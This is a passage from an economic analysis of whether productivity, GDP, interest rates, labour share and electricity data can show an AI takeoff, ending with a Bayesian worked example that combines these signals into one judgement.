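TFP is the better measure of the effect of using AI, but it is published late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, released in November 2026, covers 2025. TFP grew only 0.8% that year, so more than half of the 2.2% rise in labour productivity came from more equipment per hour worked and from changes in the workforce, as one would expect in a building boom. It is too early to judge coding agents by TFP, because they became widely useful only at the end of 2025 and annual data for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

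Other countries are a useful comparison because their firms can buy mostly the same AI models, even if they build far fewer data centres. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts average growth in the G7 economies at 1.1% a year between the release of ChatGPT and the third quarter of 2025. Growth that slow across such rich economies would be surprising if using AI had greatly raised output by then.

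The White House contrasts this with 2.5% growth among members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. But the partnership was formed only in 2025, so membership can hardly have caused most of that growth. America's lead over Europe is also weak evidence about AI, because the White House attributes it to stronger productivity growth and a better business environment that existed before the AI boom.

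### How large an effect would stand out

AI's direct contribution to GDP is easier to bound than its effect on productivity. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $131 billion at the end of October, an increase of about $120 billion at an annual rate. If every dollar were a final sale of something produced in the US and replaced no other spending, this would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual US GDP growth. The whole generative AI industry earned roughly twice as much as those two companies in mid-2026, so the upper limit for the industry is about 0.75 points. If only a quarter of the industry's sales were to final users, its contribution would be about 0.2 points.

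The effect on AI's customers could be much larger, but to be detected it has to stand out from the normal variation in productivity growth. The standard deviation of quarterly growth has been 1.9 percentage points since the start of 2023, or 2.6 including 2022, when productivity fell sharply.

Rounding to 2 points, and treating each quarter's variation as independent, an average over n quarters has a standard error of 2 ÷ √n. A common rule is to take an effect seriously when it is at least two standard errors from zero. An effect of d points a year has an even chance of passing that test after

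n = (2 × 2 ÷ d)² quarters.

A one-point effect therefore needs 16 quarters, or four years. For an 80% chance of detection, the wait roughly doubles.

The White House collects forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP, including some from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Oxford Economics and Goldman Sachs. The highest forecast in the table below comes from a paper by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements. The last two columns convert each forecast into extra growth per year and the time needed for a 50% chance of detecting it, assuming the effect is steady, applies to the US, and raises productivity as much as GDP.

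| Forecast | Total rise in GDP | Extra growth per year | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% in 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points | 160–500 years |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% in 10 years | 0.15 points | 180 years |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% in 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points | 17–80 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in 10 years | 0.7 points | 9 years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% in 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points | 6–15 months |

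Most of these forecasts could be right and still be impossible to confirm from the quarterly figures before the ten years were up. The test would have been slow to detect even the boom that began in 1995. It has a 50% chance of detecting an increase of 1.5 points after about two years, and an 80% chance after three and a half.

The true waiting times could be shorter than the formula implies, because some errors cancel out and averages may settle faster. For example, statisticians may record output in one quarter that belonged to the next. The waiting times could also be longer, because productivity growth has shifted between about 1.5% and 3% for years at a time for reasons unrelated to modern AI. However many quarters of data are available, distinguishing an AI effect from such a shift requires evidence on which firms and industries caused the change. Researchers at Stanford have applied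 more formal statistical tests.

Productivity grew by 2.1% over the past year, almost exactly its long-run average, and the standard error over four quarters is about one percentage point. AI is therefore unlikely to have added much more than two percentage points to productivity growth, unless something else was holding it down at the same time.

This limit is low enough to test some optimistic claims. One participant in the online debate about revenue relied on an estimate that AI is worth six times what customers pay for it. If all of that value appeared as extra output, and half of AI sales were to American customers, the industry's sales growth would have added about 2.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026. That is slightly more than is easy to reconcile with the data. The estimate may be too high, or much of the value may come later or not be counted in GDP.

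A takeoff in output would show clearly in GDP figures. The 19% annual growth in Christiano's slow takeoff is about 16 points above normal, or eight times the standard deviation of a single quarter's growth. Even an extra five points would probably be noticeable within two quarters. Normal GDP growth therefore shows that such a takeoff has not begun, but it provides little information about AI capability or about dangers that could arrive before growth accelerates.

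### Why productivity has not clearly accelerated

The simplest explanation is that AI's effect on productivity is small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 15%. Multiplying these figures gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7% over the whole decade. His GDP forecast is somewhat higher because he expects firms to invest more as well.

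The multiplication is hard to dispute, but its inputs come from an earlier generation of AI. If AI took over 20% of tasks and saved 30% on them, the gain would be 6% over ten years. Early experiments measured how much AI helped with single tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive. Agents that complete whole projects could affect more work and save more on it. The calculation also leaves out any acceleration of scientific research, which could matter most in the long run.

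Acemoglu's low estimate concerns what the economy can produce once AI is in use, so a burst of construction is weak evidence against it. The White House nevertheless suggests that AI investment has already ruled out the lowest forecasts, because it raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That figure is far above the 0.3 and 0.6 points that Carpinelli and colleagues found for the same two quarters after subtracting imports.

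Another explanation is that firms invest in a new technology before they benefit from it. As a result, the statistics understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves five of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning how it works. Their work is an investment, but the accounts do not record it as one, so measured productivity falls by 5%. If the redesign eventually makes all 100 employees 15% more productive, measured output per worker rises by 21%, from 95% to 115% of its original level.

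Such a delay has good precedent. The White House traces many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that businesses bought in the 1970s and 1980s. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. That result is equally consistent with a J-curve and with AI not being very useful to those firms.

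People can use a J-curve to explain away disappointing figures indefinitely unless they specify how large the hidden investment is. For unrecorded investment to hide one percentage point of growth, firms would have to increase it by about $320 billion every year. Holding it at a high level would not be enough, since growth depends on the change. American spending on AI may be rising by about $120 billion a year, so each additional dollar would have to come with nearly three dollars of extra unrecorded spending on reorganisation. That seems possible for a year or two, but less plausible for a decade.

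Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti emphasise weak links, the tasks that AI cannot yet do, such as the clinical trials that hold up new drugs however fast AI designs them. The same mathematics limits automated AI research when experiments are scarce. If AI can do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by at most a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

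where σ again measures how easily one input can replace another. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Automating 10% of the economy then raises output by 11%, automating half of it doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies output by ten.

Steady automation can therefore lead to accelerating growth. If AI took over another 10% of the original tasks each year, output would grow by 11% in the first year and 100% in the ninth. Output would already have doubled over the four years from the end of the second year to the end of the sixth, so this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. On this formula, and ignoring ordinary growth, takeoff is fast only if AI takes over more than a quarter of the economy's original tasks each year.

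*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects a much slower takeoff, in which growth accelerates for decades but output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. This result depends on people continuing to do many of the essential tasks. Someone who expects AI to do virtually all of them within a few years can agree that weak links, the essential tasks with the lowest productivity, limit output and still forecast explosive growth.

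Measurement error is the remaining explanation. Free services are one source of it. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians may also record some AI servers as intermediate inputs when they should count as investment. The accounts may also miss some of what American chip designers earn from hardware made abroad. Such errors could hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth. To hide a full point, the unrecorded benefits would have to rise by about $320 billion every year, or roughly $2,400 per American household, which is probably more than free chatbots add.

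| Explanation | What should happen next | Would a later sharp rise fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is small | TFP growth stays near its usual rate even as AI spreads | No, unless AI becomes capable of far more work |
| Costs come before gains | Firms that reorganised early pull ahead, and national figures follow some years later | Yes, and the figures would exaggerate it |
| Weak links | Large gains in some tasks, small gains overall, and growing demand for what AI cannot do | Yes, once AI takes over most of the remaining tasks |
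| Measurement error | People and firms benefit visibly while official productivity stays ordinary | Only if the benefits move into goods and services that statisticians measure well |

These explanations can all be partly true, and we can't yet tell them apart using national figures. Data on individual firms would be more useful. If companies that adopted AI in 2023 are still no more productive than similar companies by 2028, the J-curve will look much less plausible. If they are far more productive but hold only a small part of the market, national productivity could rise sharply as they grow or as others copy them. If weak links are limiting the gains, we should see patterns within firms such as software teams writing code many times faster but releasing products only slightly faster.

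### Whether the gains are already visible

Some economists think the acceleration has begun. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and suggested that the economy was moving into the rising part of the J-curve. The first official figure for growth between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025 was 2.8%, which supported his view. Later revisions lowered that figure to about 2.5%, and average productivity in 2025 was only 2.2% higher than in 2024.

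U.S. productivity growth has also been strong over a longer period. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts it at 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and calls this well above trend. Adding the four quarters since then lowers the average to 2.6%.

Productivity growth of 2.6% a year was 1.1 points above the 2007–2019 average of 1.5%. The standard error over fifteen quarters is about 0.5 points, so that gap is just over two standard errors and statistically significant by the usual test. But growth was only 0.4 points above the average since 1947, a gap that could easily be chance. Starting in 2023 also makes growth look faster, because productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022. Measured from the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, which equals the average since 1947.

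Even if productivity growth has accelerated since the 2010s, AI cannot explain the start of the acceleration. Productivity was already growing at 4% to 5% in the middle of 2023. At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of only $2.1 billion, less than a hundredth of 1% of US GDP. Whatever raised productivity then could still be raising it now. AI is a more plausible cause in 2026, when businesses were spending far more on it, but productivity has grown more slowly over the latest year than it did in 2024.

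The figures also would not show how long a clear rise in growth would last. Baily and colleagues compare three inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but once every workplace had one, growth returned to normal. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and let firms redesign their factories, which led to further inventions. The microscope made research more productive, so it could raise growth for much longer.

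"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. A productivity boom like that of 1995 to 2004 would fit the dynamo and be compatible with slow institutional change. A takeoff requires AI to act like the microscope, speeding up the research that leads to better technology, including better AI. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that this has started in AI research, but it would hardly show up in GDP, because the company's entire run-rate revenue equals about 0.25% of the US economy.

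## Checking interest rates, income shares and electricity use

GDP can show a takeoff in output only after it has started, but some other figures could move sooner. Interest rates depend on what investors expect, and electricity use rises as soon as a data centre switches on. The division of income between workers and owners of capital should shift once machines replace human work on a large scale. All three also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

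### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of such indicators to show whether the economy is approaching a "singularity", after which AI makes growth accelerate sharply. The results below come from his 2017 draft, which puts the singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year. The paper was published in 2021 as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

Computing has become cheaper very quickly without speeding up the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If it is above 1, firms use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that computers and software, or information capital, take a rising share of costs. The economy can produce more of this capital, which it can't do with labour, so growth accelerates. If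 the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and cheaper computing eventually makes little difference.

The acceleration can take a long time. One simulation assumed an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth took about 70 years to exceed the range of the chart.

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data. The Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University later kept three of them for its own tracker.

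| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | Dropped, because consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Kept |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
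| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Kept |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now, because nobody regularly publishes estimates |

The ratio of capital to output could rise at first, as firms build data centres before automating much work, then fall as each machine produces more.

Even the two positive results suggested that a singularity was far away. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached roughly 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. This date is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes a steady rise and the theory predicts an accelerating one.

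### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents 12 indicators for the United States. The lab first called the set the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. In the June 2026 version, seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence of transformation and two showed strong evidence. The table gives the grades from the lab's 1 July update, in which the grade for real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild.

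| Indicator | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share across the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
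| Software, as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research, as a share of private business capital | Strong |
| Growth in total energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either version, and it gives the same conclusion on the project's overview page, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

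To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the indicator's history, typically from 1997 to 2019, and models how it fluctuates around that trend. The lab then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019 and compares the indicator's latest one-year average with them. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

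The simulations are centred on the trend's value in 2010 and don't extend the old trend past that point, so an indicator that has kept rising at its old pace can still get a strong grade. The lab chose this because it wanted persistent trends to count as evidence, and indicators that had been falling to recover before they counted.

This is why the two strong readings are such weak evidence about AI. Suppose capital's share of income kept rising by 0.47 points a year after 2010, and its random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95th percentile would be about 3.3 points above the 2010 level. The share would pass that threshold in about 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and would be 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026.

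The lab says both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, and doesn't report that either has sped up. Both readings were likely with or without an AI takeoff, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Nordhaus also warns that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in capital's share.

Some of the milder readings could be chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong grade. In July, four of the ten indicators other than the two long-running trends had one of these grades. If the ten were independent, four or more would get such grades by chance about 12% of the time. Several of them move together, which makes a cluster of high readings more likely than that.

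### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Most of the tracker's indicators describe what has already happened, but real interest rates could move years earlier. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

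The standard consumption formula makes this precise. Suppose someone gives up $1 of spending today in exchange for $(1 + r) next year. The later money is worth less to them for several reasons. They are impatient, they will be richer and so need it less, and they might not be alive to spend it. They are indifferent between spending and lending when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ ÷ (1 − p),

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, p is the chance of extinction during the year, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone with twice as much to spend values an extra dollar half as much.

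With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If people are certain of 30% growth, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, the rate is 31%. If they expect 2% growth but a 10% chance of extinction that year, the rate is 14%.

Investors are rarely certain, so a more realistic example is a ten-year bond that might span a takeoff. Suppose growth is 2% for five years. Then either it stays at 2%, or AI raises it to 30% for the remaining five. A promise of $1 in ten years is worth $0.743 today in the ordinary case and $0.221 in the explosive one. If q is the chance of explosive growth, the bond's price is

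(1 − q) × 0.743 + q × 0.221.

The table converts this price into a yearly yield. The last column replaces explosive growth with extinction after five years, in which case the bond is worth nothing.

| Chance of the event | Yield if the event is explosive growth | Yield if it is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

If investors became convinced that a takeoff was coming, the yield would rise enormously, but if they saw only a 10% chance of one, it would rise by about a percentage point, well within its normal range of movement.

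During 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds yielded roughly 2% and thirty-year ones roughly 2.5%. In July 2026 the Stanford lab described the ten-year rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The formula gives a yield above 2% even with no chance of a takeoff, so the level of yields can't be converted directly into a probability. Changes in yields are somewhat more informative. On these assumptions, a rise of two percentage points would correspond to about a 25% chance of explosive growth within the decade. But ten-year real yields were around 4% in early 2000, when few investors can have expected AI to transform the economy.

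Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years tended to be faster. The bonds have existed for only a few decades, so each country provides two or three separate ten-year periods. The researchers also found that real rates rose when forecasters expected faster long-term growth, and they used surveys of inflation expectations to extend their data to 89 countries. None of this evidence includes growth close to 30%.

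They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could push share prices up or down. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and the prospect of human extinction also lowers share prices.

### Objections to the interest-rate test

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, they concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Bond yields alone cannot show which is true.

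The bond market could be wrong about takeoff for a long time. If only a few traders expect one, they would have to sell a great many bonds to move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. They also have little reason to try, because they couldn't collect on a bet on extinction, and a bet on explosive growth would pay out when everybody is already rich. Their profits would be useful only if other traders came to agree with them before the takeoff.

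Yields also move for other reasons. A government that runs larger deficits has to sell more bonds, and may have to offer a higher yield. Inflation-protected bonds give a real yield, which excludes expected inflation but still rises if a central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down. Borrowing for data centres can push yields up too, even if lenders expect only ordinary profits. A rise would be better evidence that investors expect transformation if it appeared in long-term real yields across many countries, including those with small deficits and few data centres.

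The direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly gives people more of what they already buy, extra money will matter less to them. But if it brings new goods, such as treatments that greatly extend life, people might save more now to afford them.

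Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Unlike the simple formula, the model includes different kinds of people. For example, if most gains from AI went to owners of capital, workers who feared losing their wages might want to hold more safe bonds.

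Nordhaus also wrote in the 2017 draft that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, where capital keeps becoming more productive. The Stanford lab expects rates to rise, because more productive capital should earn a higher return.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases. Under the simple formula, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. But yields might also fall because traders had expected an even better model, even if they still expected AI to be transformative. If Maresca is right, falling yields could even be a sign of rising expectations.

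A takeoff driven by software alone might not affect yields in advance. Most of the evidence would be inside a few companies, and outsiders could become convinced only months before the takeoff transformed the world. Kokotajlo's point of no return could also pass while investors still expected ordinary growth. Low yields are therefore reasonable evidence that investors do not expect a takeoff soon, but much weaker evidence that one won't happen.

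### Whether AI can grow without human work

A fast takeoff in output requires the economy to grow much faster than its workforce. Adding machines can achieve this only if they need very little human labour to build and run. The labour share, the part of income paid to workers, is a rough measure of how much production still depends on labour.

In the standard growth model, if the workforce is constant and capital keeps pace with output, then

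output growth = TFP growth ÷ labour share.

| Labour share | Output growth if TFP grows 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |

The same 1% improvement in technology therefore has a much larger effect when labour matters less. The extra growth would take a lot of investment. If the economy's capital is worth three times its yearly output, growing by 20% a year means investing 60% of output, before replacing old equipment.

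Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. By year 80 of Nordhaus's simulation, wages were growing 200% a year, even though almost all income went to owners of capital.

The Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for an economy escaping its main constraint. Before then, the constraint was land, which supplied food, firewood and fodder for working animals. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then rose over the next two centuries. Around 1800, growth increased sharply, and wages grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

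That acceleration came more from land becoming less important than from faster productivity growth. Rents hardly rose after 1750, even though rapid growth in population and capital should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. Steam power is a likely reason, because coal could replace other fuels and animal power while using very little land.

The analogy suggests that a fast-growing industry can remain limited for a long time, then grow much faster once a new technology removes the limit. Towns and early manufacturing grew for two centuries before 1800 while the economy still depended on land. Computing has likewise grown for decades in an economy that depends on labour. But labour has far more uses than land did, so it may be much harder to replace with AI. America's labour share has also fallen only slowly so far.

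The change in the labour share should appear in AI's own supply chain before it appears in the whole economy. Suppose a customer pays a developer $100 for AI. The developer pays its staff $20, keeps $20 as profit and spends $60 renting computing power. The cloud company pays its staff $5, keeps $15 and spends $40 on chips, buildings and electricity. If $15 of that $40 ends up as wages at the suppliers, workers receive $40 in total, so the labour share of the supply chain is 40%. Using only the developer's accounts would give 20%.

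Price changes can lower the labour share even when AI hasn't replaced anybody. If a chip shortage allows the chip maker to charge $20 more and everyone passes on the cost, the customer pays $120. Workers still receive $40, so their share falls to 33%. A useful estimate would therefore also count the hours of human work needed to supply a given amount of computing power.

Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of the labour share of the AI supply chain, or of how it is changing. Such an estimate would need to cover AI developers, chip design, chip factories and their equipment, data-centre construction and electricity. The nearest substitute is Stanford's measure for electronics, which traces each dollar spent on electronics back through the suppliers to calculate how much goes to capital. A result of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human labour.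 In July 2026 capital's share was flat or slightly falling, which is mild evidence against a move towards production without human labour. But the measure covers all electronics and leaves out much of what AI needs.

Even if the AI supply chain needed no workers, it would have to become most of the economy before labour stopped limiting total growth. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy doubles in a year, it adds only five percentage points to growth.

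Employment figures may show earlier signs of AI replacing workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to compare jobs by how much of their work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release, while employment in the least exposed has grown 2.0%. The gap is much smaller across all ages, where employment has grown 1.1% in the most exposed jobs and 2.0% in the least exposed.

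The decline among young workers is too small to affect the national labour share much. They held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample when ChatGPT came out. If 38% of them worked in the most exposed jobs, the same share as in the whole sample, the fall is equivalent to about 0.1% of all jobs each year. AI may also not be the cause. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

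### Electricity use

Electricity use is a useful check because data centres need power however their owners do their accounting. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, and the United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. Adding ten gigawatts of data centres in a year would therefore raise generation by about 2%. That should be fairly easy to see, because American generation hardly grew between the late 2000s and 2020.

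The Stanford lab reported only a slight increase in the growth of electricity generation in July 2026. Data centres probably contributed, but hot summers, electric cars and new factories raise electricity use too. Figures for the regions where companies have built the most data centres would be better evidence than the national total.

Total energy use, which the lab graded neutral, helps distinguish a data-centre boom from broad automation. Data centres mainly raise electricity use, while broad automation would also need energy for mines, factories and transport, so electricity use and total energy use should both rise. Electric cars complicate the comparison because they increase electricity use while reducing petrol use.

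Neither indicator measures how much useful work AI does. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Developers who switch to chips that are twice as efficient can double their computing power without using more electricity. Better software also lets existing chips do more, so a software feedback loop could begin while electricity use stayed flat. Limits on grid connections could also hold down electricity use while demand for AI rose quickly.

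## Combining the signals into one judgement

No single economic figure can show whether takeoff will be fast or gradual, so anyone using the data has to combine several weak pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. Start with the odds of a gradual takeoff, which are its probability divided by the probability of a fast one. Then multiply by a likelihood ratio for each observation:

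new odds = old odds × ratio for revenue × ratio for capex × ratio for productivity.

Each ratio is the observation's probability under a gradual takeoff divided by its probability under a fast one, as in Christiano's calculation. A ratio of 2 turns even odds into 2 to 1, which raises the probability of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 67%.

### A worked example

Takeoff speed here means how fast AI capability increases and, for simplicity, any takeoff longer than about a year counts as gradual. All the probabilities and ratios are illustrative.

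In December 2025, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that takeoff would take under a year. With that figure as the prior, the odds of a gradual takeoff are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Only evidence from 2026 should change these odds, because the forecaster already knew about earlier revenue.

**Revenue.** OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $131 billion in ten months. Christiano's calculation spreads the fast view's probability of takeoff evenly over each tenfold increase in revenue up to $10 trillion. About 2.5 of those increases remained at $30 billion, and 1.9 remain at $131 billion. Under the fast view, the chance of reaching $131 billion without a takeoff was about 75%. Under the gradual view it was practically certain, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3, in favour of the gradual view.

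The four hyperscalers' capex was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Both views predict heavy spending, but a gradual takeoff depends a little more on new chips, because the software feedback loop behind a fast one can run on existing chips. Someone who already knew about the revenue might have given capex growth this fast a 55% chance under the gradual view and 50% under the fast view, a ratio of 1.1.

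American productivity grew by 2.1% over the latest year, close to its long-run average. If takeoff will be fast, productivity growth should hardly change beforehand, so the chance of an ordinary year was perhaps 95%. If takeoff will be gradual, the gains might already have begun to show, so the chance was perhaps 80%. The likelihood ratio of gradual to fast takeoff is therefore 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84. This makes ordinary productivity growth slight evidence for a fast takeoff, although people often cite it as evidence against one.

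The new odds of a gradual takeoff are 2.33 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 0.84, or about 2.8 to 1, which is a 74% chance. Even in a year of record revenue and capex, the economic data lowered the chance of a fast takeoff only from 30% to 26%.

Readers with other expectations would choose different ratios as well as a different prior.

| Reader | Chance of fast takeoff before | Revenue | Capex | Productivity | Chance of fast takeoff after |
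|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 30% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Expects a software feedback loop | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 74% |
| Expects broad automation | 15% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 11% |

Readers who expect a software loop always thought AI could earn more than $1 trillion before takeoff and that developers would want all the chips they could get, so they learn nothing new from revenue and capex. Readers who expect broad automation think it depends heavily on building more computers, so they learn more from rapid capex growth. But they also expect automation to take many years, so ordinary productivity in 2026 doesn't surprise them.

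The same data have pushed these two readers further apart because they disagree about what the data would look like before each kind of takeoff, not because either has made an arithmetical mistake. If the software-loop reader used the undecided reader's ratios, their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff would fall from 70% to 66%.

Direct evidence about AI research can easily outweigh all three economic figures. If METR's findings at Anthropic were twice as probable under a fast takeoff as under a gradual one, the undecided reader's probability of a fast takeoff would rise from 26% to 42%.

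### Common errors

It is easy to overcount evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios for figures that measure much the same thing. Revenue, capex and chip sales all rose in 2026, but they overlap and are largely driven by demand for AI. If each figure had a ratio of 1.3 and someone treated them as independent, the combined ratio would be 2.2, and a 70% chance of a gradual takeoff would become 84%. If capex and chip sales added nothing to what revenue had already shown, the right answer would be 75%. You can avoid this mistake by asking how surprising each figure would be to someone who already knew the others.

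In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared real events with its *AI 2027* scenario. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so a simple average gave compute almost half the weight. That average put progress at 75% of the predicted pace. The group preferred to give each category equal weight, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%.

People can also easily mistake evidence that powerful AI is near for evidence that takeoff will be fast. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance if AI research is automated by 2028, and 25% if it happens later. New evidence raises their estimate of the chance of automation by 2028 from 30% to 70%. Their overall estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff rises only from 30% to 36%.

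Forecasters' track records are also much better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how long takeoff will last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

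Davidson treats the timing of automation and the speed of takeoff as separate questions, and thinks METR's findings are stronger evidence for early automation than for a fast takeoff. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds, but people disagree about whether it will.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines think the difficulty comes afterwards, when AI has to learn from data in other fields that is slow to collect, and nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds.

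Revenue can be evidence that takeoff will be both earlier and slower. In the AI Futures Project's revenue method, faster revenue growth gives an earlier date for the Automated Coder, and in Christiano's calculation, higher revenue makes a gradual takeoff more likely.

Another error is to choose the window after seeing the data, which is especially tempting with Anthropic's uneven growth in 2026. Suppose someone tries five independent windows, each with a 20% chance of showing an acceleration when nothing has changed. The chance that at least one will show an acceleration is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

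Choosing the standard of comparison afterwards causes the same problem. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, finds AI revenue well below the run rate of about $100 billion he predicted, but the AI Futures Project found revenue ahead of its own scenario.

People also treat the lack of a visible effect in a lagging series as disproof. Suppose AI had added one percentage point to annual productivity growth since the start of 2026. After three quarters, the usual statistical test would have about a 13% chance of detecting it. A negative result would be 87% likely with the effect and 98% likely without it, so it should lower the odds that the effect exists by only about a tenth. A negative result is strong evidence only against much larger effects, of around five points.

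### How the AI Futures Project combines its evidence

The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions, grades its predictions and explains why its forecasts change. Its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, which extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, how much the leading developer earns, and how long a coding task AI can complete (its time horizon). Each forecaster chose their own weights and gave the most to the coding speed-up. Time horizon is easier to measure than the speed-up, while revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability.

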